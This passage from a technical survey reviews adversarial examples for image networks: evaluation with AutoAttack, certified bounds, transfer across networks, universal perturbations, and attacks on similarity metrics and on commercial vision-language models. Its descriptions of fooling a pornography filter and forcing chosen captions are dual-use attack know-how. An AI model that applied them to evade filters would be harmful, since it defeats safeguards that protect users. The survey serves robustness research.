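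An evaluator should be suspicious if one large step works better than many small ones, or if an attack that uses gradients does no better than one that uses only the network's outputs. A larger budget for changing the image should produce more errors, and an unlimited one should bring accuracy down to zero, since the attacker could then replace the whole picture. If random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, the search is at fault. Athalye and colleagues warn that these checks may not catch every case of gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for treating masking as a matter of degree, with a metric that would allow comparisons between networks.

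### AutoAttack

PGD with poor settings can overstate a network's robustness even when the network has no unusual defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed two common choices, a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget. At set points it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving the step, it continues from the best image found so far.

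They also proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. It divides the correct logit's lead over its nearest rival by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and the attack tries to push this ratio below zero. Logits of 10, 8 and 5 give a ratio of 2/5 = 0.4. Logits of 1,000, 800 and 500 also give 0.4, so multiplying the last layer by 100 no longer hinders the attack.

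AutoAttack combines four searches and counts an image as misclassified if any one of them succeeds. The first is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and the second is Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the new loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn. The third is FAB, a minimum-norm attack that, like DeepFool, repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes how FAB can restart from random points half as far from the image as the best perturbation so far. The fourth is Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help.

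Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 networks from published defences. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for all but one network, where the two differed by 0.03 percentage points. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

No single search was reliable on every network. One CIFAR-10 network was 89.48% accurate against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% accurate against Auto-PGD with the new loss. On another network, FAB found no new errors, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44% and the four searches together reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack found more errors than any of the gradient searches on eight of the nine MNIST networks. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, so a network that does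 well on it may still fail against an attack designed for that network.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) examined whether we can learn more from the path of a search than from its final result. He recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. He trained one network on adversarial examples with an L∞ budget of 0.1 and another with a budget of 0.2. Their average losses rose similarly during the attack, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness.

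This comparison is limited because the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the robust accuracies were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. Still, the results show that robustness at one budget may be a poor guide to robustness at twice that budget. The gradient directions also differed, staying fairly steady between the first steps for the network trained at 0.1 but much less so for the more robust network, trained at 0.2. Durgule measured the final accuracies using only PGD, so a more varied set of attacks might lower the 68.24%.

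### Proving that no closer example exists

A failed attack doesn't prove that no misclassified image lies within a given distance. A proof must cover every image within that distance at once.

For a network built from ReLUs, the nearest misclassified image can in principle be found exactly. Once we fix which units pass their input on and which output zero, the network becomes linear, and a standard solver can find the nearest misclassified point for that combination. An exact method has to solve or rule out every combination. If 20 units could go either way, there are up to about a million combinations, and with 300 there are up to 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification programs can rule out many combinations together, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of such units.

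Proving a lower bound on the distance takes less computation, but the bound may be far below the true value. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) lists several families of methods, including linear approximation, semidefinite programming, interval bound propagation and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image. Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel value with the range it may take, then works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no adversarial example exists within those pixel ranges.

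This takes only about twice as much computation as classifying the image, but the ranges can be far too wide. Suppose two units both output the same pixel value, which may lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but the method treats the two ranges as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers until the bound is useless, so researchers usually train networks to keep the ranges narrow.

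A proof gives a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper bound, so when the two are close, the true figure is known to within a small margin. For one MNIST network trained in this way, Croce and Hein cite a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at an L∞ budget of 0.3, and AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%. They wrote in 2020 that on CIFAR-10 with large budgets, networks with provable guarantees could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarially trained ones.

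## Does one perturbation fool other networks and other images?

DeepFool, PGD and similar searches use one network's gradients to alter one image. The perturbations they find might depend on quirks of that network's weights or that image. To check, researchers test the altered image on a second network or add the same perturbation to other images. Transfer is when a perturbation made for one network, called the source network, also fools another.

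### Transfer between ImageNet networks

Szegedy and colleagues had seen adversarial examples transfer between small MNIST networks. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested five large ImageNet classifiers: VGG-16, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. They took 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly, altered them to fool one network, and tested the altered photographs on the other four. They also made perturbations for four networks at once, by averaging the networks' probabilities, and tested them on the fifth.

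| Network tested | Accuracy, one source | Accuracy, four sources | Gives the chosen label, one source | Gives the chosen label, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 19–39% | 0% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 13–38% | 1% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 17–34% | 2% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 19–21% | 6% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 5–18% | 5% | 1% | 11% |

When Liu and colleagues used one network to make untargeted perturbations, a second network misclassified at least 61% of the photographs. But when they aimed for a particular wrong label, the second network gave that label in at most 4% of cases. Using four networks to make the perturbations raised this to between 11% and 46%.

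These perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 levels out of 255 when made using one source network, and about 17 (untargeted) or 30 (targeted) when made using four. A limit of 8/255 on each colour value would keep the root-mean-square change to at most 8 levels. Perturbations of less than 2 levels still fooled the source network but transferred poorly to other networks. Gaussian noise caused far fewer errors than the adversarial perturbations and never produced the chosen label.

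Liu and colleagues also sent altered photographs to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose networks and training data they did not know. Among the images altered to get a chosen wrong label, Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true subject to 57% of those made with VGG-16 and 76% of those made with four networks. It gave labels close to the chosen one to only 2% of the VGG-16 images and 18% of the four-network images. The researchers judged these matches by eye.

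Perturbations can transfer between the five networks, even though the networks' gradients were nearly at right angles to one another, because a long enough step along one network's gradient can still cross another's boundary. Suppose the cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients is 0.05 and the second network's boundary is flat. A step along the first network's gradient then reaches that boundary if it is 20 times as long as the second network's minimal perturbation. Minimal perturbations on ImageNet are so short that a step of this length is well within the sizes Liu and colleagues used.

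They also plotted the networks' labels on a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. The regions where the five networks gave the correct label had similar outlines, and all were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. VGG-16's region also contained a small hole of misclassified images that the other four lacked. An adversarial example in such a hole would not transfer to the other networks, which may partly explain why very small perturbations transfer poorly.

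### How many directions do two networks share?

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many mutually perpendicular directions around an image lead to misclassification. They treated the loss near the image as linear, so a step along the gradient raises it fastest. If a fraction α of the rise from a full-length step along the gradient is enough to change the label, a step of the same length in any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least α will also change it. At most 1/α² of these directions can be perpendicular to one another. If a fifth of the rise is enough, there are up to 25.

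They then tested these directions on MNIST networks, using perturbations with an L2 length of 5. For two fully connected networks, an average of 44 directions fooled the source network, and 25 of these also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the source network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. For two convolutional networks, 15 directions fooled the source network, and only about 2 of these also fooled the second.

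The counts depend heavily on the maximum length allowed for the perturbation. A length of 5 is a root-mean-square change of about 46 levels per pixel, which is easy to see. Under the same linear approximation, halving the length doubles α and cuts the number of directions to a quarter.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the networks' decision boundaries were. In the adversarial direction, the source network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the source network's. So a perturbation slightly longer than the minimum needed to fool the source network will often fool both. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in directions towards images of other classes.

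They computed one of their perturbations without using a network. For classifiers that distinguish 3s from 7s, they took the average 3 and the average 7 and moved each image a distance of 4 towards the other class, along the difference between the two averages. Some images then showed a faint trace of the other digit, but the correct label was still obvious. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one.

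### One perturbation for most photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that changes a network's label for most photographs in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). They started with a perturbation v of zero and went through a set of training photographs one at a time. If adding v already changed a photograph's label, they moved on. Otherwise they used DeepFool to find the smallest further change that took the photograph across a boundary, and added that change to v.

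Whenever v exceeds the size limit, they trim it to that limit, as PGD does. They go through the set repeatedly until v changes the network's labels for a large enough share of the photographs.

They made one perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, using 10,000 training photographs and an L∞ limit of 10/255. The table shows how often each perturbation changed a network's label for 50,000 other photographs.

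| Source network | Labels changed in the source | Labels changed in the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42–72% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 40–74% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 46–51% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39–46% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 56–73% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 54–74% |

The rates for the photographs used to build the perturbations were almost the same. A perturbation built for GoogLeNet from only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, changed the labels of more than 30% of new photographs. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) describes a different method that reached 56% with only 16 images. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) describes a method that uses no training images and produces perturbations that look different for each architecture.

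A network has many universal perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training photographs, they obtained perturbations for GoogLeNet that looked similar but were nearly at right angles to one another. The network gave most altered photographs one of a few labels, which may occupy large regions of the space of images.

On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with an L2 length of 2,000 changed 85% of labels, while a random vector of the same length changed 10%. These lengths are for pixel values from 0 to 255, and the average photograph has a length of about 50,000 on that scale. Random noise would need an estimated length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most photographs.

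The boundaries near very different photographs are partly aligned. If they faced in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would be little better than random noise. To compare these directions, the researchers collected the minimal perturbations for many photographs, since each shows which way the nearby boundary faces. Most lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images. A random vector of length 2,000 drawn from the 100 most important of these dimensions changed the labels of 38% of new photographs.

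Training on universal perturbations helped only a little. After five more rounds of training on a mix of ordinary and altered photographs, a new perturbation changed 76.2% of VGG-F's labels, down from 93.7%. Repeating the procedure did not help further.

### What limits transfer

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred published methods under the same conditions. Most of their tests use ResNet-50 as the source, 1,000 ImageNet photographs and an L∞ limit of 16/255, four times the usual RobustBench limit for ImageNet. The networks tested include vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly combine information from all of them. The table shows how often networks gave any wrong label.

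| Search on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformer-based networks | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 33–55% | 12–19% | 40.0% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 18–37% | 8–16% | 39.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 37–58% | 15–28% | 40.6% |
| Best method (OPS) | 99.8% | 99% | 91–97% | 60.9% |

Perturbations found in ten steps fooled ResNet-50 far more often than those found in one step, but fooled the other networks less often, because the longer search fitted them too closely to ResNet-50. Momentum, which combines each gradient with those from earlier steps, reduces this overfitting. OPS, which averages over many random changes to the image, reduces it much further. A low transfer rate may therefore be due to the search method as much as to real differences between the networks.

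Architecture still matters for weaker methods. Averaging over four convolutional source networks raised the momentum search's success rate against transformer-based networks from 15–28% to 32–68%. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that perturbations transferred much less from Inception v3, a convolutional network, to a vision transformer than in the opposite direction. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found transfer rates of 91–93% among vision transformers and 72–82% among convolutional networks. But belonging to the same family does not always help. In Liu and colleagues' tests, perturbations made for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than perturbations made for the other two ResNets did.

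Robust training limits transfer more than the table suggests, because Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, even when the network would also mislabel the unaltered photograph. Adversarially trained networks make many errors on unaltered photographs, and these probably account for most of the roughly 40% success rate of the three simpler searches.

Perturbations designed to produce a chosen label now transfer to other networks much better than they did in 2016. With up to 300 steps, L2T, the best method for this task, made other convolutional networks give the chosen label for 79–89% of images and transformer-based ones for 42–94%. L2T succeeded on only 0.2% of images with the adversarially trained network, while OPS, which did much worse on the ordinary networks, succeeded on 45.2%.

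The training data matter too, because they determine which patterns a classifier can use. Tramèr and colleagues first trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to distinguish 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. Only the quadratic classifier could use this clue, because it can multiply the two values, and the product is negative for a 3 and positive for a 7. Both classifiers were still easy to fool, but the perturbations no longer transferred, which shows that two equally accurate classifiers can have different weaknesses.

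### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and reply in text. Many use an image network from CLIP, a system trained to give a picture and its caption similar representations. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used up to 64 CLIP networks to make universal perturbations with an L∞ limit of 12/255. The same perturbation could disrupt different CLIP networks and larger vision-language models across several datasets and tasks, such as classifying pictures, writing captions and answering questions.

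Success rates vary widely. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports that its method succeeded in about 19% of untargeted captioning tests, slightly more often than X-Transfer. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that universal perturbations worked notably worse when the data, the model and the task all changed. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) found that targeted perturbations transferred much better between models with similar image networks.

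Perturbations made for a single image can do better. *DarkLLM* also tested whether an earlier method, M-Attack, could make commercial models' captions match content chosen in advance. It succeeded for 66% of images on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 34% on GPT-5-mini, and for 53% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% on the newer Gemini 3 Flash. The newer models were fooled less often, although GPT-5-mini is also a smaller type of model than GPT-4.1. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows individual successes against GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so transfer still occurs, though these examples don't measure how often.

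### Why one training run cannot be the cause

A network's weights depend partly on chance, because training starts from random values and uses the images in random order. If adversarial perturbations worked only because of these chance effects, they should affect a network from another training run about as much as random noise does.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether perturbations made on some networks also fool others. They used ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and made perturbations that caused the source networks to classify 20 images of one class as a chosen wrong class. These perturbations worked about as often, or slightly less often, on networks that weren't used to make them. However, the limits on perturbation size were large. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the smallest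 limit was 0.25, about eight times the usual 8/255.

The researchers also perturbed the networks' inner representations directly. These perturbations fooled the networks they were made for but mostly failed on the others, though they occasionally worked at the first layer. The representations therefore depended on chance differences between training runs, while the networks responded to pixel changes in largely the same way.

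The same perturbation can fool networks with different architectures, as well as networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate halves of MNIST. Shifting images by the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 also fools classifiers, though computing that difference requires none of their weights. The cause must lie at least partly in something the networks share, such as the patterns in their data, their general design or the way people train them, because an accident of one training run could not produce these results. Any explanation must also allow for differences between networks, since perturbations that are very small or closely fitted to one network often fail on another.

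## How can a network rate two different pictures as more alike than two near-identical ones?

A label gives only a rough idea of how a perturbation affects a network, because an image near a decision boundary can change label after moving very little. The representation φ(x), the list of numbers the network computes at an inner layer, shows how far the image has moved. Many image-search and filtering systems use no labels and treat two pictures as similar if their representations are close.

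Take an image x, a near-copy x′ that looks the same to people, and a different picture y. Measured in pixels, x′ is much closer to x than y is. But for many networks one can find an x′ for which

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ < ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

Because x and x′ are near-copies, either can serve as the reference. With x′ as the reference, the inequality becomes ‖φ(x′) − φ(y)‖ < ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖. Some systems replace Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two representations.

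A network's design doesn't guarantee that distances between images stay in the same order. Suppose the network's map φ multiplies differences in one direction by 20 and differences in another by 0.05. A near-copy that differs from an image x by 0.5 in the first direction ends up 10 away from it, while a picture that differs by 60 in the second ends up 3 away. A classifier needs some stretching and shrinking because it has to bring very different photographs of dogs together and keep dogs apart from wolves.

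### How far a changed label must move the representation

In most classifiers, each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last inner layer, φ(x), plus a constant. Suppose a network labels x "cat", and the "cat" logit leads "dog" by m. Let w be the list of "cat" weights minus the list of "dog" weights. Replacing x with x′ changes the lead by w · (φ(x′) − φ(x)), which can't be larger than ‖w‖ times the distance the representation moves. If the network labels x′ "dog", the lead has fallen by at least m, so

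‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≥ m / ‖w‖.

With a lead m of 6 and a ‖w‖ of 2, the representation must move at least 3. If the perturbation δ has a length of 0.3, φ has stretched it at least tenfold, so the Lipschitz constant of φ is at least 10. In general, the constant is at least m / (‖w‖ ‖δ‖). An adversarial example therefore gives a lower bound on the constant, whereas Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds on AlexNet's Lipschitz constants.

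A near-copy of a picture can get a different label and still be closer to the original in the network's representation than any different picture is. But a different picture can also be closer than the near-copy. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, and the label is "cat" whenever the first is positive. One cat photograph is at (3, 0). Its near-copy is at (−0.1, 0), so it is labeled "dog" and is 3.1 away from the original. A photograph of another cat in another room is at (3, 2), only 2 away from the original. The second number can vary freely because the label doesn't depend on it.

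In this example, any picture that the network labels "dog" is at least 3 away from the first photograph. So if y belongs to another class, the near-copy may have to move well past the boundary before y is closer to the first photograph than the near-copy is.

### Giving one photograph the representation of another

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, searched directly for such near-copies. They took a source photograph x and a guide photograph y, usually of another class, and looked for the x′ that

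minimises ‖φ(x′) − φ(y)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < δ.

Here δ is a limit on the change to each colour value, usually 10 levels out of 255. The search used L-BFGS and no labels. Most tests used CaffeNet's layer FC7, which has 4,096 numbers and is the last inner layer before the logits.

The table gives the average distance from the altered photograph x′ to the guide, divided by the distance from the source to the guide. A value below 0.5 means x′ is closer to the guide than to its source.

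| Layer and weights | δ = 5 levels | δ = 10 | δ = 15 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC7, trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| FC7, random | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Conv2, trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Conv2, random | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

A ratio of 0.12 means that, in the network's representation, the altered photograph's distance from the guide is 12% of the original distance between source and guide. Its distance from the source must then be at least 88% of that original distance, so it is more than seven times as far from the source as from the guide. Suppose that source and guide differ by 70 levels in a typical colour value. A change of at most 10 levels is no more than a seventh as large, yet it moves the representation at least 88% as far. Relative to its size in pixel values, the change therefore moves the representation at least six times as far as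 the difference between the two photographs does.

The search rarely failed. With a limit of 5 levels, the ratio stayed above 0.8 in only 0.1% of more than 20,000 pairs. In a separate test on 100 pairs, CaffeNet gave 95% of the altered photographs the guide's label and none the source's label. Five other networks, including GoogLeNet and AlexNet, gave the guide's label to between 97% and 100%.

Sabour and colleagues also compared the distance between each altered photograph and its source with the average distance between two training photographs of the source's class. With a limit of 10 levels, the network placed 92% of the altered photographs farther from their near-identical sources than that average.

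The researchers also checked whether the altered photographs' representations were unusual, even though they lay near the guide's. For CaffeNet, 71% of the altered photographs had exactly the same three nearest neighbours among the training images as the guide, and for GoogLeNet 87% did. Statistical models fitted to the representations around the guide also described the altered photographs well. They were much worse at describing adversarial examples made by the method of Szegedy and colleagues, which aims only at a wrong label. A detector that looks for odd representations would therefore have trouble with the altered photographs.

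Lower layers were harder to manipulate. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the representations, those from early layers resembled the source and those from later layers resembled the guide. The number of dimensions in a layer doesn't explain this in any simple way, because the search came closer to the guide at the third convolutional layer than at an earlier layer with fewer dimensions.

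They also tested whether near-linear behaviour could explain the result by repeating the search on a linear approximation of the network around the source image. This search never brought the representation closer than 80% of the original distance, whereas the ordinary search reached 50% or less at most layers. The guided perturbations therefore seem to depend on how the network's gradients change, even over such small changes to the image.

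The search also worked on the random networks in the table, which had not been trained on photographs. When the random weights were chosen so that each layer treats its input directions evenly, the FC7 results were nearly the same as for the trained network. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture itself may be responsible. But a random network may place most photographs close together, in which case bringing one near another is weaker evidence of how the network compares pictures.

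On a small network for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method worked for some images, but others needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. It often failed at FC7 on a version of CaffeNet further trained to recognise photographic styles. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered photographs on average, but they usually did not give the guide's label.

### Reversing judgements that people agree on

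Sabour and colleagues judged by eye which pictures looked alike. Other researchers have used recorded human judgements, in which people look at a reference picture and two others and choose which of the two is more similar to the reference. A similarity measure agrees with them if it gives the chosen picture the smaller distance from the reference. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 such triplets from the BAPPS dataset. In each triplet, all five people had chosen the same picture, and the two candidates were distorted versions of the reference, for example blurred or compressed. They altered the candidate that the measure had rated closer to the reference, to try to make the measure rate the other one closer. They counted a reversal only if the alteration stayed within the attack's limit, which for PGD was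 about 4 levels out of 255 per colour value.

| Similarity measure | Agreement before the attack | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance (L2) | 80% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 90% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% |

The last two columns cover only triplets where the measure's result had matched people's judgment. SSIM compares local statistics of the images, such as contrast, while LPIPS and DISTS compare the images' activations in the inner layers of neural networks.

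The pixel distance is a useful baseline because a perturbation can change it by no more than the perturbation's own length. PGD can therefore reverse its ranking only when the two distances are already close, which it did for 24% of the triplets. The much higher rates for LPIPS suggest that its networks magnify the changes, although the margins of different measures are hard to compare. DISTS agreed with people almost as often as LPIPS but was about as hard to reverse with PGD as the pixel distance, so a network-based measure need not be as easy to reverse as LPIPS.

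The single-pixel results are weaker evidence because the patches were only 64 × 64 pixels and a changed pixel can be visible. Ghildyal and Liu judged visibility by looking at the images and did not ask people to compare the triplets again after the attack.

Their triplets contain distorted versions of one picture. The variations in the NIGHTS dataset differ in pose, perspective, colour, shape or the number of objects, so it is closer to the case of a near-copy and a different picture. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked measures that were further trained on this dataset's human judgements. One of them, DreamSim, joins the representations of CLIP, its open-source counterpart OpenCLIP, and DINO, a network that learns from images without labels. This time they perturbed the reference picture. The columns give the perturbation's maximum L2 length.

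| Measure | No attack | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9% | 29.9% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 95.5% | 72.3% | 42.3% | 11.8% | 3.3% |
| DINO | 94.5% | 81.9% | 59.0% | 19.3% | 6.4% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

On a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of length 0.5, spread evenly, shifts each colour value by a third of a level, and a change of length 2 shifts each by 1.3 levels. DreamSim agreed with people on unaltered pictures more often than any other measure in the table, but it was less robust than two of the three networks it combines. With changes of length 2, it rated the wrong picture as more similar over 99% of the time. Random choices would be wrong about 50% of the time, so the attack reverses the order.

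Ghazanfari and colleagues also tried to alter 500 ImageNet photographs so that each was as far as possible from the original in DreamSim distance. With the length of each change limited to 1, the average distance rose from 0 to 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees. In the examples they show from the triplet attack, the DreamSim distance from an original to its near-identical copy is about the same as the distance to a picture of something quite different.

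More recent networks trained on larger datasets have the same weakness. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested CLIP and DINO without further training on human judgements. Under an L∞ limit of 4/255, agreement with human judgements on the NIGHTS dataset fell from between 82% and 87% to 0% for four versions of CLIP, and from 90.2% to 1.1% for DINO. Changes made without an attacker can matter too. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measured how far common image changes move the representations of large, commercially developed networks, and found limited robustness.

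### Misleading an image search

An image search ranks the pictures in a collection by their distance from a query, so an attacker who can reverse comparisons can also change the ranking. In *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) wrote the desired ranking as inequalities between distances and searched for a perturbation that satisfied them. They could move chosen pictures up or down the results by altering either those pictures or the query. They tested the attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and photographs of products sold online. Their defence made the ranking only moderately more robust.

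Croce and colleagues attacked a filter for pornographic images. The filter compares a query with 1,500 stored pictures and gives it the category of the nearest one: safe, unsafe or in between. The attacker knows the network but not the stored pictures, and alters the query to move its representation towards those of 16 other safe pictures. Using CLIP as its network, the filter recognised 91.6% of unsafe pictures before they were altered and 4.2% after changes of up to 8/255. It put 89% of the altered pictures in the safe category because the stored pictures nearest to them were now safe ones, although the altered pictures looked much the same as before.

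### Pictures that people cannot tell apart

The inequality is about whether x and x′ look the same, and small pixel changes are only a substitute for that. In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov avoids pixel norms and starts from a person's ability to tell inputs apart. He calls two inputs Doppelgängers if they are "indiscriminable" to a person at a given time, meaning that the person can't draw on any knowledge that they are distinct. He shows two pictures of a cat that he says most people cannot tell apart. MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, labels one "tabby" and the other "Persian".

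His definition implies a limit on any classifier, because two images can each be indistinguishable from a third yet distinguishable from each other. Suppose people can't tell two brightness levels apart when they differ by less than 2%. Levels of 100 and 101 then look the same, as do 101 and 102, and 102 and 103, but 100 and 103 look different. If a classifier labels 100 "dim" and 200 "bright", its label must change somewhere as brightness rises in steps of 1, however it was trained, and people can't distinguish the two levels on either side of that change.

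The argument applies to photographs only if such chains connect them. If a chain of pictures, each indistinguishable from the next, ran from a cat to a truck, any classifier using both labels would give two Doppelgängers different labels somewhere along it. If no chain links the classes, a classifier without this fault exists, although Kamberov says that it may be very rare. The argument also doesn't explain the ostrich images. A classifier could make its unavoidable errors only on pictures that people find ambiguous, but networks mislabel near-copies of clear photographs.

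### When a network treats different pictures as the same

The inequality can also hold because φ(x) and φ(y) are too close together. Some of this closeness is unavoidable, because CaffeNet takes in 154,587 numbers and computes only 4,096 at FC7. If we approximate the network as linear around an image, at least 150,491 independent directions of change leave the FC7 representation unchanged. A good classifier should ignore many changes, such as a dog moving to the left of the picture, but not changes that turn the dog into something else.

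In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) produced an extreme case with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps those with the highest scores. Sabour and colleagues describe the results as two-dimensional patterns that networks classify as common objects, often with 99% confidence. People don't see those objects in them. Sabour and colleagues find these images less surprising than their own, because natural photographs occupy only a small part of the space of images and networks are not trained on the rest.

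A network's representation of an image can be as misleading as the label it assigns. Croce and colleagues started with a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels until CLIP's representation of it pointed in nearly the same direction as that of a chosen photograph. The result looked like noise. CLIP can therefore rate a photograph as more similar to noise than to a near-identical copy of itself. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the number of dimensions of the set of images that CLIP assigns to a class.

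Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied this failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They used networks that can run backwards, so that every output corresponds to exactly one image. The output consists of the logits, which determine the label, and other numbers that don't affect it. The researchers combined the logits of one image with the other numbers from a second image and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second one but had exactly the same logits as the first. The logits had therefore left out much of what people use to recognise the object. The researchers attributed this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it.

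Metamers are physically different stimuli that people perceive as the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They generated images and sounds that produced the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural image or sound, then asked people to identify them. People often could not recognise the ones matched at a late layer. Other networks often failed too, which suggests that some of what each network ignores is particular to that network and not required by the task. Changes to the networks made the metamers easier to recognise but did not close the gap with people. A network's robustness to adversarial examples did not fully predict how recognisable its metamers were, so the two problems are at least partly separate.

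### Robustness can make a network ignore too much

Making a network less sensitive to small changes is safe only if small changes never alter what a picture shows. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested this assumption in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. They altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images by less than the limits commonly used in research, then showed the images to people online. Participants often said that an original and its altered version showed different digits or objects.

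This creates a problem for a network with a large guaranteed radius. Suppose a change of length 2 makes people read a handwritten 3 as an 8, and a network provably keeps its label for every change of length less than 3. The network must then call the 8 a 3. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed digits so that human labellers gave them a new class. The changes were small enough that robust networks, some of them provably robust, kept the old label. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks worse at classifying these images.

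Their conflict arises when the budget is larger than the distance at which the true class changes, so not every gain in robustness is harmful. This is more likely to happen with simple digits than with detailed photographs. It also depends on the norm used to measure the change. A limit that allows a few strokes to appear can be too large for digits, even if random changes of the same size would look like faint grain.

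### What more robust similarity measures cost

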